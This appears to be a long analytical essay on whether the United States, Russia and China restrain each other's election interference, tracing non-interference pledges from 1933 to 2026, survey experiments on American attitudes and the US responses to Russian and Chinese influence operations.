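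If the American decline was real, Russia did not reciprocate. Way and Casey's count of Russian interventions rises sharply from 2015. One possible reason is that nobody outside Washington could see the American restraint. Putin said in 2017 that the United States was interfering in elections all over the world, and officials in Kyiv, Brussels and London told Shimer they assumed the CIA still did so often. Former spy chiefs have an interest in denying this, and their accounts are not entirely consistent. John Brennan said there had been no attempt to influence a democratic election under George W. Bush or Barack Obama. Leon Panetta, another of Obama's CIA directors, said the agency had on rare occasions influenced foreign media before a vote.

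The number of interventions can also fall simply because earlier ones failed, though on a chart the drop would look like mutual restraint. O'Rourke's dataset of American attempts to change foreign governments by any means between 1947 and 1989 contains 64 covert attempts and six overt ones. In the late 1940s and 1950s, the United States ran covert operations against the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies, nearly all of them by supporting dissidents. It then largely avoided offensive operations against consolidated Soviet allies until the last decade of the Cold War. O'Rourke attributes this gap to the failure of the first wave, which achieved nothing and showed Washington how hard it was to overthrow a well-established communist government. Operations against Soviet allies succeeded only 10.3 per cent of the time, compared with 69.6 per cent for operations against America's own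 allies.

O'Rourke's account offers a little evidence of deterrence, because fear of war limited how much help Washington could give rebels in the Soviet sphere. But Washington feared Soviet armed force, not that the Soviet Union would do the same thing in America. Secret election interference was far more successful. The favoured side took power in 12 of 16 operations, though O'Rourke warns that many of those parties might have won without help.

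The two datasets also show how much a total depends on what counts as one case. O'Rourke treats covert American support for Italian parties from 1947 to 1968 as a single operation, whereas Levin counts each election separately and finds eight American interventions in Italy by 2000. Researchers would need Levin's finer division to study whether one intervention provoked another.

Fulde-Hardy and François (2024), in *IGP Releases New Dataset of Online Foreign Information Operations Targeting Elections*, set out to track how tactics had changed since Russia's 2016 campaign. Counts of online operations have the further problem that they include only operations someone has uncovered. A year with few recorded operations could mean that states held back, or that they had become better at hiding.

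Researchers can study restraint more directly by examining elections in which a power could have intervened but did not. Levin's book examines three American decisions not to intervene, in Venezuela in 1958, the Philippines in 1965 and Greece in 1967, though none of these countries could have seriously retaliated in the United States. Bubeck and Marinov (2019), in *Actors, Policies, Strategies*, sample about 10 per cent of all elections since the Second World War and list the potential interveners for each, so their data can include the powers that stayed out.

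That would let researchers compare how a power acted after its rival interfered and how it acted after its rival held back. Even then, only records of the decision could show why a power stayed out, as they did for Iraq. So far, those records show American officials who feared exposure, hypocrisy and their own country's vulnerability, but no documented case in which Washington or Moscow stayed out of the other's election because the other had stayed out of its own.

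## Pledges of non-interference and what became of them, 1933 to 2026

Rival powers have exchanged or offered promises to stay out of each other's politics since at least 1933. These promises, and complaints that they were broken, leave a record that unspoken restraint does not. Only the more recent promises mention elections. Earlier ones covered revolutionary propaganda, false press stories and the theft of trade secrets, which are similar enough to election interference to help test whether promises change how rivals behave.

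### The letters of 1933

The United States had refused to recognise the Soviet government ever since the Russian Revolution. On 16 November 1933 the White House and Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet commissar for foreign affairs, exchanged letters that established diplomatic relations. In one of them Litvinov made four promises:

1. The Soviet Union would respect America's right "to order its own life" and would not interfere in its internal affairs in any way.
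2. It would restrain its officials, and every organisation that it controlled or helped to fund, from any act "overt or covert" that could harm order or security in the United States. This included propaganda for changing the political order by force.
3. It would not host or support armed groups that wanted to fight the United States, or host any group that claimed to be its government.
4. It would not host any group that aimed to overthrow the American political or social order.

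Franklin Roosevelt replied that the "Executive of the United States" would follow the same policy, within the limits of the Constitution and the law. He therefore promised nothing on behalf of Congress, the courts, newspapers or private citizens. Eighty-five years later, Grigsby raised the same difficulty about Russia's offers.

Washington feared communist agitation directed from Moscow, where the Communist International, or Comintern, had its headquarters. The Comintern treated the American Communist Party as its American section. The party ran candidates for office, so instructions from Moscow could affect elections as well as strikes. The Soviet government remembered American interference too. American troops had been in Siberia during the Russian civil war, and Litvinov gave up all claims arising from that expedition in the same exchange of letters.

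The letters set up no procedure for checking compliance, but checking was easy because the Comintern published its proceedings. In August 1934 Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, listed five breaches in a telegram published by the State Department as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt)*. The earliest came in December 1933, weeks after Litvinov's promise, when American communists attended a Comintern meeting in Moscow that adopted a programme binding on every national party. In January 1934 the Comintern's leadership sent a radio message urging the *Daily Worker*, the American party's newspaper, to become an "agitator and organizer" of workers' struggle. Hull's staff had the Russian transcript of the December meeting, and the newspaper had printed the radio message.

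Hull told the American ambassador, William Bullitt, to warn Litvinov that more such acts would damage relations. Before the Comintern's world congress met in Moscow in the summer of 1935, the State Department reminded Bullitt that its definition of a violation included any discussion there of the American party's policies, any resolution about activities in the United States, and any participation by American communists.

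The congress went ahead with Americans taking part, and on 25 August Bullitt delivered a formal protest. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State* (Bullitt, 1935) reports that Nikolai Krestinski, a senior Soviet diplomat, said before reading it that he would reject it if it concerned the congress. The next day Alexander Troyanovsky, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, complained of a campaign by "some persons in this country" against the Soviet government. According to the press statement that the State Department forwarded to Moscow, he quoted the Bible's rebuke to people who see the speck in a brother's eye but not the beam in their own. The formal Soviet reply of 27 August insisted that Moscow had always honoured its commitments and had made none about the Comintern.

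Roosevelt then had to choose between breaking off relations, which would have meant admitting that his one diplomatic triumph had failed, and backing down, which would have angered voters. Time's *In a Red Hole* describes how he and his advisers considered the choice for four days. In the end Hull only issued a public statement, which accused Moscow of a "clean-cut disregard and disavowal" of its pledge and warned that relations could suffer, and the two countries kept their embassies.

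Everyone knew who had met in Moscow and what they had decided, so poor attribution cannot explain this failure. The wording was also broad enough, since Litvinov had promised to restrain any organisation that the Soviet government controlled or funded, but Moscow denied responsibility for the organisation that had met there, much as it later denied responsibility for the Internet Research Agency. In terms of the model of repeated dealings, the victim almost always caught the breach but had little reason to punish it, because the only serious penalty available would have hurt Roosevelt at least as much as it hurt the Soviet Union.

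### The AIDS story

The best candidate for a Soviet retreat came half a century later and concerned the claim that the United States created the AIDS virus. An Indian newspaper had published the claim in 1983, and Soviet media took it up in October 1985. A year later the "Segal Report", an East German study, claimed to prove it. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), the campaign then grew from "a minor irritant" into a cause of major damage to America's image abroad. Moscow spread the story, which was not about an election, with the methods it used for political disinformation, including planted articles and friendly foreign newspapers.

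American officials disagreed over how to respond. Some of their letters are in *Soviet Active Measures*, a folder from a White House adviser's files at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library. At a joint health committee meeting in April 1987, Surgeon General C. Everett Koop told the Soviet delegation that the United States would not work with it on AIDS research while the campaign continued.

Three months later, CIA's *The Continuing Soviet Disinformation Blitz* (1987), a memorandum of 13 July, reported that Moscow was still publicising a wide range of accusations despite Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Two days after that, Charles Wick, who ran the US Information Agency, proposed a harsher penalty, which was to suspend other scientific exchanges that Moscow valued until the AIDS story stopped.

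George Shultz, the secretary of state, refused, writing that the United States took part in these exchanges because they served its own interests, not as a favour to the Soviets. The United States would continue to refuse cooperation on AIDS but would not extend that refusal to the rest of science. Frank Carlucci, the national security adviser, took a position between the two. He noted that Soviet scientists were increasingly worried about the disease, "so we may have some leverage", and suggested looking again at health and biomedical projects.

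CIA's *Worldwide Active Measures and Propaganda Alert* (1987) reported that AIDS disinformation from Soviet sources had declined markedly between August and November. In September an East German scientist publicly rejected the Segal Report. In October a pro-Soviet newspaper in Ghana that had often spread the story reported that the United States had not invented the virus. On 30 October *Izvestiya*, a Soviet government newspaper, reported that two Soviet scientists had called such stories irresponsible.

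The CIA attributed the change mainly to two things: AIDS was getting worse inside the Soviet Union, and the United States was refusing joint research while the campaign lasted. It added that the story had already appeared in 80 countries and 25 languages and had probably reached the point of diminishing returns. Repeating the claim could also have backfired, because countries suffering from AIDS wanted help more than an argument about where the disease came from.

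The timing fits this account but does not prove it. Koop announced the refusal in April, Wick saw no improvement by mid-July, and the decline began in August. A large bureaucracy might take four months to change course, but the Soviet epidemic was also growing then. The CIA presented its explanation as a belief, and the American letters do not show how Soviet leaders made the decision.

Public exposure may also have played a part. In August the State Department published a long report on Soviet disinformation. The *Chicago Tribune* reported that Gorbachev angrily pulled out a marked-up copy of the report during talks with Shultz in October, and that Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze had told Shultz in September that Moscow would try to stop the AIDS story. The CIA kept the *Tribune* article in the same file as Farnsworth's *K.G.B. Runs Commerce Unit, U.S. Says* (1987). Both conversations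 took place after the decline had begun, so they cannot have started it.

Whatever the exact mix of causes, the United States withheld something else Moscow wanted, which was not reciprocity in kind. It did not threaten to spread lies about Soviet laboratories or offer to stop telling any. Unlike breaking off relations in 1935, this was a penalty American officials were willing to keep in place.

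### A promise to stop lying

Gorbachev made a broader promise only after the AIDS campaign had begun to shrink. Cull (2021) recounts in *The forgotten process* that Wick raised the subject at a State Department lunch during the Washington summit of December 1987. Gorbachev replied, "No more lying, no more disinformation", and proposed regular talks on information between the two governments.

The promise did not stop the rest of the disinformation. In April 1988 the US Information Agency (USIA) reported that the KGB's operations had not changed significantly, according to a Czechoslovak news agency digest in minulost.cz's *Active Measures in the Era of Glasnost*. The USIA's list of recent campaigns still included the AIDS claim, along with an invented American "ethnic weapon" that spared white people and a story that Americans were murdering Latin American children for their organs. The organ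 story had started in 1987, the year the AIDS story declined. In November the CIA had predicted that Moscow would make up for the loss of the AIDS campaign with others that played on race.

The two governments had already begun to discuss propaganda in January 1986. According to Cull, Leonid Zamyatin, a Soviet propaganda chief, complained to Wick that films such as *Rocky IV* portrayed Russians as villains. Wick answered that American audiences decided which films succeeded, and that Hollywood often annoyed the Reagan administration too. At the Reykjavik summit that October, Wick offered to help Soviet broadcasters reach American listeners if Moscow stopped jamming Western radio, but then discovered that American law barred foreigners from owning radio stations. Once again, private media and the law limited what an American official could deliver.

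The formal talks that followed Gorbachev's promise were more productive. At one session in 1988, according to an American participant's account in the Foreign Service Journal (2023), Wick complained again about the AIDS story, and Soviet officials at first denied the charges. But Leonid Dobrokhotov of the Communist Party's propaganda department admitted that Soviet scientists had rejected the story long before. A second Soviet official conceded that the foreign ministry had sometimes issued "incorrect information".

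In September 1988 the two sides discussed an early-warning system in which an embassy that spotted a false story could alert the other government and ask for a prompt correction. By the last round of talks, in February 1990, both sides regarded disinformation as a minor problem and had apparently kept a commitment to print corrections, according to Cull. A government could correct a false story without admitting that its intelligence service had planted it.

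The longer record also supports the view that Soviet behaviour improved for a time. The U.S. Information Agency's *Soviet Active Measures in the "Post-Cold War" Era* (1992) concluded that crude anti-American disinformation fell markedly between 1988 and 1991. This finding is more credible because the agency had an interest in describing the threat as serious. It wrote the report for the congressional committee that set its budget, and argued in it for continued monitoring.

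The U.S. Information Agency, however, attributed the decline to Gorbachev rather than to the talks. It said he had decided to pursue Soviet aims through conciliation because the Soviet Union could no longer compete with the West militarily. When hard-liners regained influence in late 1990, crude disinformation partly returned. Soviet operatives had meanwhile turned to other kinds of manipulation. In 1990 and 1991, for example, they played on Western fears that a Soviet collapse would create aggressive new states with nuclear weapons.

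Cull gives the talks more credit and argues that they worked better than most people remember, as long as the two countries were roughly equal. The accounts are compatible if Gorbachev's change of policy made restraint possible and the talks gave officials a way to maintain it. The talks alone probably would not have restrained a Soviet leader who still wanted the campaigns.

### The 2015 accord on trade secrets

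In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. American officials feared that Chinese hackers were stealing valuable technology from American companies. China had reason to fear sanctions, which the Obama administration was preparing in the weeks before Xi's visit. American prosecutors had also charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in 2014.

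Marten told BuzzFeed News that some critics had seen the accord as a capitulation by Obama, but that experts had since come to agree it did at least some good. Marten cited a 2016 report by the security company FireEye, which found that Chinese hackers had carried out fewer attacks on American targets. Private security companies can observe some of these attacks because they investigate break-ins for their clients.

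The decline in FireEye's figures began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents announced the accord, so not all of it can be credited to the accord. The company pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military, public exposure of Chinese hacking and pressure from Washington. Some of the remaining hackers may also have become harder to detect.

The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and linked the men to China's Ministry of State Security. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so holding back probably no longer protected China much from American economic penalties.

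The accord was easier for Washington to accept than a pledge about elections would be. The US government said it already refrained from stealing secrets for American companies, so it gave up nothing it wanted to do. Russia wanted much more in return for staying out of American elections.

### Russia's offers, 2017 to 2020

In July 2017, Sergei Ryabkov took a Russian proposal to Washington that addressed the obvious American concern that Russia would interfere again in the 2018 midterms. Goldsmith quotes a description of the proposal as a "sweeping noninterference agreement" that would have barred each government from meddling in the other's domestic politics.

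American officials objected to giving up democracy promotion and also thought the timing was wrong. One said that the two countries first needed to build confidence. Goldsmith added two other obstacles. The United States still lacked a full account of what Russia had done in 2016, and Donald Trump, who may have benefited from the interference, denied that it had happened, so few Americans would have trusted him to negotiate its end.

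The TASS report *US avoids re-committing to non-interference in Russia's internal affairs* (2018) gives a different version, from an unnamed source in the Russian Foreign Ministry. The source said Moscow had merely asked Washington in 2017 to reaffirm the promises of 1933. The Trump administration, by this account, considered the request for two months and then wrote that it did not understand how the idea could "further bilateral relations", an answer the source called baffling.

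A return to the 1933 letters would have suited Moscow in some ways. Litvinov's promises covered any organisation that received government money, so the same promise from the United States could have affected groups such as the National Democratic Institute. The Soviet government had also shown in 1935 that it could accept this wording and still deny responsibility for an organisation based in its capital.

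Moscow again proposed exchanging non-interference promises in June 2018, in a letter to Mike Pompeo, the new secretary of state. TASS reports that Pompeo's refusal arrived shortly before Trump and Putin met in Helsinki that July. Three days before the meeting, American prosecutors charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers with hacking Democratic organisations and leaking their emails in 2016. Agreeing to the exchange that week would have looked like forgiving the hacking and leaks.

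Russia continued to deny that it had interfered. The Foreign Ministry source said Moscow was always ready to reaffirm the commitment, but the Americans did not want to guarantee that they would stay out of Russian affairs. TASS published the story on the 85th anniversary of the letters, ten days after the midterms. The Kremlin could use even a rejected offer to present Russia as the side willing to make promises.

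The 2020 offer was more detailed. On 25 September, less than six weeks before the US presidential election, Sergei Lavrov read out a statement from Putin. According to The Moscow Times' *Putin Proposes Election Non-Interference Pact With U.S*, it proposed mutual guarantees against interference in domestic affairs, including elections, and referred specifically to digital technology. It also called for renewed talks between officials, an agreement to prevent incidents in cyberspace, and a worldwide promise not to strike first with digital weapons.

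Lavrov said there was no basis for accusing Russia of undermining American elections. But US intelligence officials said at the time that Moscow was again manipulating social media in Trump's favour, and the National Intelligence Council later concluded that Putin had authorised influence operations against Joe Biden's candidacy. On 19 October John Demers, the assistant attorney general for national security, announced charges against six Russian military intelligence officers and dismissed Putin's proposal as cheap propaganda.

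The Kremlin also had grievances that autumn. The opposition politician Alexei Navalny had fallen seriously ill in August, and laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden had identified the poison as Novichok, a Soviet-era nerve agent. According to The Moscow Times, Russian officials called the Western accusations a disinformation campaign. If Putin expected guarantees of non-interference to end such criticism, no American government could have given them.

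Putin's statement, as The Moscow Times reported it, included no method for checking compliance or settling disputes. Saradzhyan's plan for each side to help investigate the other's complaints would have provided one, but Russia refused to acknowledge any past operation, which suggested such investigations would have been difficult.

The United States rejected these offers, so nobody can know whether Russia would have kept its word. Russia's operations at the time do not prove the offers were insincere, since countries often negotiate a ceasefire while still fighting. But Russia could have made its offers more convincing by staying out of one American election. It interfered in 2020 instead, which gave American officials little reason to believe that an agreement would change its behaviour.

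### China's assurances about the 2024 election

Xi privately told Biden at their summit in California in November 2023 that China would not interfere in the 2024 presidential election, according to people familiar with the conversation. Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi repeated the assurance to Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in January 2024. Biden had sought a commitment about American elections, and there was no public sign that the United States gave one about Chinese politics in return.

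In April 2024 Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, said that the United States had seen evidence of Chinese attempts to influence and "arguably interfere" with the coming elections. By the autumn, US intelligence agencies had found that China was trying to influence some congressional races, mainly by opposing candidates of either party whom Beijing saw as a threat to its interests over Taiwan. They did not think it was trying to affect the outcome of the presidential race.

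Xi kept the promise if it covered only the presidential contest, which China left alone, but China broke it if it also covered congressional races. The public accounts of the conversation do not make clear which the two presidents had in mind.

The promise also probably did not change anything, since China behaved in 2024 much as it had in the two previous elections. The National Intelligence Council had judged that China did not try to change the outcome of the 2020 presidential election, when no such assurance was in place. In 2022 US agencies concluded that Chinese officials had tacitly approved efforts to influence a handful of midterm races. The simplest explanation is that China had already decided which races were worth the risk, and Xi promised Biden something it was already doing.

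### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026. Their governments then said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

It is unclear whether an influence operation would count as an "AI-related incident". CBS News links the phrase to its coverage of unexpected or worrying behaviour by OpenAI's systems, and mentions the channel alongside crisis communications. Both details suggest the two governments were thinking mainly of accidents and dangerous misunderstandings, which would not include a fake video designed to sway voters.

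The channel could still be useful if the two governments chose to include such cases. Officials could report a suspicious video and ask for an explanation before making a public accusation, much as American and Soviet diplomats planned to do with their early-warning system in 1988. But a channel only helps rivals communicate. In September neither government was reported to have promised to keep AI out of the other's elections, and Russia, which was probably behind the Talarico videos a few weeks later, was not part of the arrangement.

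All three powers met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, 16 days after the American midterms. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their four-point declaration. Xi, Putin and Trump committed to reforming the United Nations, planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum, objected to international courts exceeding their jurisdiction, and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

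The declaration does not mention elections, interference in domestic politics or AI. Even its nuclear point omits AI, despite reported talks on restricting the technology in nuclear arsenals. The three leaders did agree on the immunity of state officials from foreign courts, which protects them personally but does not require them to stop any operation abroad.

### What made some pledges work better than others

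The unwanted activity clearly fell in only two cases, the AIDS campaign and Chinese commercial hacking. In both, the United States asked its rival to stop something specific. Anyone who followed the foreign press could see whether the AIDS story was still spreading, and security companies could count at least some of the break-ins. By contrast, Gorbachev's promise to end all lying was so broad that Moscow could drop one false story and start another.

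Even when the conduct was specific and visible, restraint also depended on a penalty. Hull had very good evidence about the Comintern and had defined a breach in advance, but the Soviet Union still ignored the complaint. In 1987 and 2015, by contrast, the United States had penalties it was prepared to use. Washington could refuse to cooperate on AIDS research with relatively little harm to itself, and the Obama administration had already drafted sanctions. When the penalty lost its force, as it probably did for China during the trade war, the restraint did not last.

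Washington also drew these penalties from other areas of the relationship, rather than answering disinformation with disinformation or commercial theft with commercial theft. The two cases therefore support the idea that pressure can restrain a rival, but give little support to the narrower idea that fear of retaliation in kind will. A country with few ways to influence its rival's elections might still be able to deter interference by withholding trade, technology or scientific cooperation.

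The formal promises may have contributed less than the pressure did. AIDS disinformation fell before Gorbachev's December promise, and Chinese hacking fell before the 2015 accord. But an explicit promise can help preserve a change already under way, because officials on both sides then know what to watch for and have a reason to complain when they see it.

A similar pledge about elections would have to cover something as concrete as altering voter rolls or publishing stolen campaign emails. It would also need a penalty that the victim's government would impose even if the interference had helped that government win. Neither Russia's offers nor China's assurances met both conditions. Even a pledge that met both could push a determined rival towards methods the pledge didn't cover, as when Soviet propagandists cut back on the AIDS story and spread the one about stolen organs.

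## Whether rivals are equally exposed and willing to hit back

Fear of retaliation in kind can restrain two rivals only if each could be seriously harmed by the other's interference and expects the other to respond. The United States, Russia and China are unequal on both counts. American elections are much easier for outsiders to influence, but American governments have rarely answered interference with interference, and the penalties they chose instead have not restrained those rivals for long.

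### An open system and two closed ones

Fewer than 80,000 votes in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin decided the 2016 US presidential election. A foreign operation that swayed a few voters in the right places could therefore change who governs the country. Nobody can be sure whether one has. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that too many other things affect how people vote.

Levin estimates that an intervention adds about 3 percentage points to one side's vote, which gives a rough idea of how unequal the exposure is. A shift of that size would easily have reversed the American result in 2016. In Russia's 2024 presidential election it would have changed nothing, because the authorities kept the anti-war candidate Boris Nadezhdin off the ballot and gave Putin 87 per cent in the official count. In China, the National People's Congress elected Xi to a third term as president in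 March 2023 by 2,952 votes to none.

Foreign material also reaches Americans more easily than Chinese or Russians. China blocks Facebook, X and YouTube, and Russia has been closing the channels it had left open. Its regulator restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025. From September, sellers had to install Max, a state-backed messaging app, on new phones, and in February 2026 the authorities blocked WhatsApp altogether.

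Washington has given up some of its own means of reaching the Russian and Chinese publics. In March 2025 Trump ordered deep cuts to the agency that funds Voice of America, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia, and in July his administration closed the US Agency for International Development. These moves gave Moscow much of what American officials had refused to concede in 2017, an end to democracy promotion in Russia. Trump made the cuts for domestic reasons and asked Russia for nothing in return, so they did not test whether a bargain would work. But Russian operations such as Storm-1516 continued, and there is no sign here that the Kremlin returns American restraint of its own accord.

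### What authoritarian governments fear

Russian and Chinese leaders have less reason to worry about losing a vote than about crowds in the streets or disloyalty among officials. Their laws suggest they take foreign influence on both seriously. After the protests of 2011–12, the Russian parliament required organisations that took foreign money and engaged in politics to register as "foreign agents". A 2022 law extended the label to anyone the government considers under foreign influence, even if they receive no foreign money. But the label is also useful against domestic critics, so the law is only indirect evidence that leaders fear foreign influence.

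China's protests of November 2022 show more directly what a government without competitive elections can lose. After a fire in Urumqi killed ten people, crowds in several cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns, and some called for Xi to step down. Censors deleted videos of the protests, but people in China sent them to a Chinese artist in Italy, who reposted them on Twitter, where anyone with software for getting round the censorship could watch. Within two weeks the government had dropped most of its lockdown rules. The virus was already spreading out of control and the economy was suffering, so the protests may only have hastened the decision. The artist was a private citizen, but a foreign intelligence service could do the same.

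Beijing's rules on generative AI reflect a worry that chatbots could turn people against the party. The interim measures that took effect in August 2023 forbid public AI services from producing content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment, and the internet regulator can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. Since September 2025 China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Many of these rules serve ordinary purposes such as preventing fraud, and they bind Chinese companies far more than foreign governments. But the provisions on mobilisation and foreign services make sense only if officials have this worry.

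### Whether AI makes closed systems easier to reach

AI could make these governments more exposed. The language barrier used to protect them, since few American agencies could produce large amounts of convincing Chinese or Persian. A model that runs on a personal computer also works offline, so censors can't block it by cutting the connection. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. People in China would still have to want the model and find a way to obtain it.

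In 2025, a network of more than 50 fake accounts on X urged Iranians to revolt, according to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. While Israel was bombing Evin prison in Tehran that June, the network posted a probably AI-generated video of the strike. Citizen Lab thought the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a contractor under its close supervision. A few posts drew tens of thousands of views, but genuine users engaged with the network very little, and no revolt followed. Israel holds competitive elections and Iran runs influence operations against Israelis, so a democracy and an authoritarian state could each reach the other's public. Because they were also at war, neither had much reason to hold back.

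AI also helps censors. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples, apparently built so a language model could flag politically sensitive posts. Users could evade older systems, which searched for forbidden words, by using puns and code words, but a language model can recognise a complaint however it is phrased. A government that controls the networks can check every post its citizens see, so outsiders have to get past the filter before they can persuade anyone.

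This evidence suggests that authoritarian governments have something to lose, and AI may increase what they could lose. But they will hold back only if the harm they fear exceeds their net gain from interfering, and neither Moscow nor Beijing has behaved as if it does. Both have responded to the danger mainly by tightening control at home, which reduces their exposure without requiring them to interfere less abroad.

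### How Americans react to interference at home

The other requirement is a willingness to retaliate, which in a democracy depends partly on voters. In *What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections*, Tomz and Weeks (2019) report an online experiment on how Americans would react. In March and April 2018 they surveyed 2,948 adults who resembled the US population in gender, age, location and race. Each read a made-up account of the 2024 presidential election, in which the foreign country was China, Turkey or Pakistan.

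The researchers randomly assigned the respondents to four groups. In one group's version, the country stayed out. In the other three, it endorsed a candidate, endorsed a candidate and threatened consequences if that candidate lost, or took direct action to help a candidate. This action was giving money, spreading true or false information, or hacking into voting machines. The researchers also randomized whether the country backed the Democrat or the Republican, and the candidate it backed always won.

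When the country stayed out, only 5 per cent of respondents disapproved of its behaviour. Every kind of involvement raised that figure:

| What the foreign country did | Rise in disapproval (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Endorsed a candidate | 35 |
| Endorsed a candidate and made a threat | 52 |
| Spread damaging but true information | 75 |
| Spread lies | 81 |
| Hacked into voting machines | 85 |
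| Gave money | 86 |

Respondents objected to foreign money as strongly as to tampering with voting machines. The public apparently distinguishes the two less sharply than American officials and international lawyers, who treat tampering as much the clearer offence. Respondents also disapproved of interference that spread true information almost as much as interference that spread lies. This matters for stolen emails, since most of those Russia leaked in 2016 were genuine.

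Disapproval depended heavily on which party's candidate the foreign country backed. Among Democrats, an endorsement of the Republican raised disapproval by 53 points, while an endorsement of the Democrat raised it by 26. For threats, the figures were 71 and 38. Republicans had the same double standard in reverse, and it persisted even when the foreign country gave money, manipulated information or hacked voting machines.

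Interference also damaged trust. Among Democrats, trust in the result and faith in American democracy fell by 22 to 45 points when endorsements or threats helped the Republican, and barely moved when they helped the Democrat. To justify a public penalty, a government has to tell voters what happened, and the news itself does some of the damage the foreign state wanted. A closed government can respond without telling its public anything.

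*Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, which gives the full results, reports the same partisan split in Americans' desire to retaliate. But Americans rejected a military response even when their own party was the target. A state can therefore use election interference to divide and weaken the United States without provoking the anger that an armed attack would.

These results suggest that successful interference can install a government with little wish to punish it. This is an inference, because the experiment measured voters' opinions, not governments' choices. But the voters most eager to retaliate would be those whose candidate had just lost, while the new president would depend on those who minded the interference least. The experiment may even understate the problem, because respondents were told as fact that the foreign country had interfered, whereas real supporters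 of the winner can deny it.

### Support for interfering abroad

Voters in democracies might also restrain their own governments from interfering. Levin and Musgrave (2023), in *The Meddling American Voter?*, used surveys and experiments to test when Americans would support interference in other countries' elections. They found no taboo against it, but no automatic support for it either. Neither advancing American interests nor protecting democracy was enough by itself. Respondents were more favourable when interference would help a democratic party that also favoured American interests, or protect a long-established democracy.

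Support also rose when the researchers presented the intervention as a response to a great-power rival such as Russia. People who accept interference as a reply probably think the other side has given up its right to be left alone, which is how reciprocity is meant to work. But these experiments were about intervention in third countries, so public willingness to match Russia could lead to more interference in those countries without making the Kremlin more cautious about interfering in American elections.

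Levin and Musgrave found that people surveyed after election day in 2020 were less willing to approve of interventions in defence of democracy than people surveyed before it. Domestic politics can apparently change Americans' support for interference abroad within weeks, so public opinion is an unreliable basis for a threat that has to last for several elections.

Public support also depends on the method. In experiments published in 2021, the same two researchers found that Americans usually preferred open interference to covert interference and opposed spreading fake news about a candidate. So the public might support some reply to an operation like Storm-1516, but would probably dislike one that used fake videos. Public opinion constrains Russian and Chinese leaders far less, so replying with the same methods is politically easier for them than for an American president.

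### What Washington did after 2016

Obama responded to Russia's 2016 election interference on 29 December, three weeks before leaving office. He expelled 35 Russian officials, closed two Russian compounds and imposed sanctions on two intelligence services, four military intelligence officers and three companies. According to The Washington Post, officials had also discussed releasing intelligence that would embarrass Putin. Obama did not take this option, which was the closest to retaliation in kind.

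Putin at first expelled nobody. Michael Flynn, Trump's incoming national security adviser, had asked the Russian ambassador not to escalate the dispute. The incoming government was thus trying to limit the effects of a penalty for interference meant to help it, much as one would expect from the surveys.

But Congress and prosecutors can also retaliate. In July 2017 the House voted 419 to 3, and the Senate 98 to 2, for a law that tightened the sanctions and made it harder for Trump to lift them. Trump signed it reluctantly. Russia retaliated against the sanctions by ordering the United States to cut 755 people from its diplomatic missions. In 2018 Robert Mueller's prosecutors charged 25 Russians over the 2016 operations, but none has stood trial. Retaliation may therefore still happen under a government that benefited from foreign help, if legislators and prosecutors can act independently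 of that government.

None of this produced quick restraint. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the Internet Research Agency's activity rose after the 2016 election, by 238 per cent on Instagram and 59 per cent on Facebook. The committee measured from election day, so the increase began before the expulsions, but the operation continued well into 2017.

The United States used a more direct method in 2018. Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, first sent messages to individual Russian operatives to show that it knew who they were. On the day of the midterm elections, it cut off the Internet Research Agency's internet access for about a day, as The Washington Post reported the following February. Trump confirmed the operation in 2020. The operation disrupted the agency but was not retaliation in kind, since Cyber Command did not interfere in Russian politics.

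The operation may have protected the 2018 vote count from a last-minute burst of false claims, but its longer-term effect is doubtful. By early 2020, people linked to the Internet Research Agency were using staff in Ghana and Nigeria to run accounts aimed at Americans. Facebook and Twitter removed the accounts that March. The day before the November 2022 midterms, the agency's founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, boasted that Russians had interfered in American elections and would continue to.

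The best sign of restraint is the National Intelligence Council's report that, unlike in 2016, it saw no persistent Russian effort in 2020 to get into election infrastructure. Russian hackers took some voter data from state and local networks, but the council thought this was probably part of a wider campaign not aimed at the election. Fear of retaliation could explain the change, but so could better-protected systems or a Russian judgement that propaganda was cheaper and worked well enough. Russian influence operations continued, which fits the argument that rivals can more easily keep to a limit on tampering than to one on persuasion.

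Even that limit was uncertain by 2024. In September the Biden administration seized 32 internet domains used for Russian propaganda, imposed new sanctions and charged two employees of the state broadcaster RT with secretly sending nearly $10 million to an American media company. Russian operatives then produced fake videos of election fraud in October and November. On election day several states received false bomb threats against polling places, and the FBI said many of the threats appeared to come from Russian email domains. An email domain does not prove who sent a message, but if the Russian state was responsible, the September penalties had failed to stop it from disrupting the voting itself.

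### Secret campaigns against China

The United States came closer to retaliating in kind against China, though its campaign did not target an election. Reuters reported in March 2024 that Trump had authorised a covert CIA campaign in 2019 to turn opinion in China against its government. A small team used false identities online to spread claims that senior Communist Party members were hiding money abroad and that China's overseas building programme was corrupt and wasteful. One aim was to make Chinese leaders suspicious enough to waste resources hunting for intruders on their closely controlled internet. Former officials described the campaign as a response to years of covert Chinese efforts to gain influence around the world.

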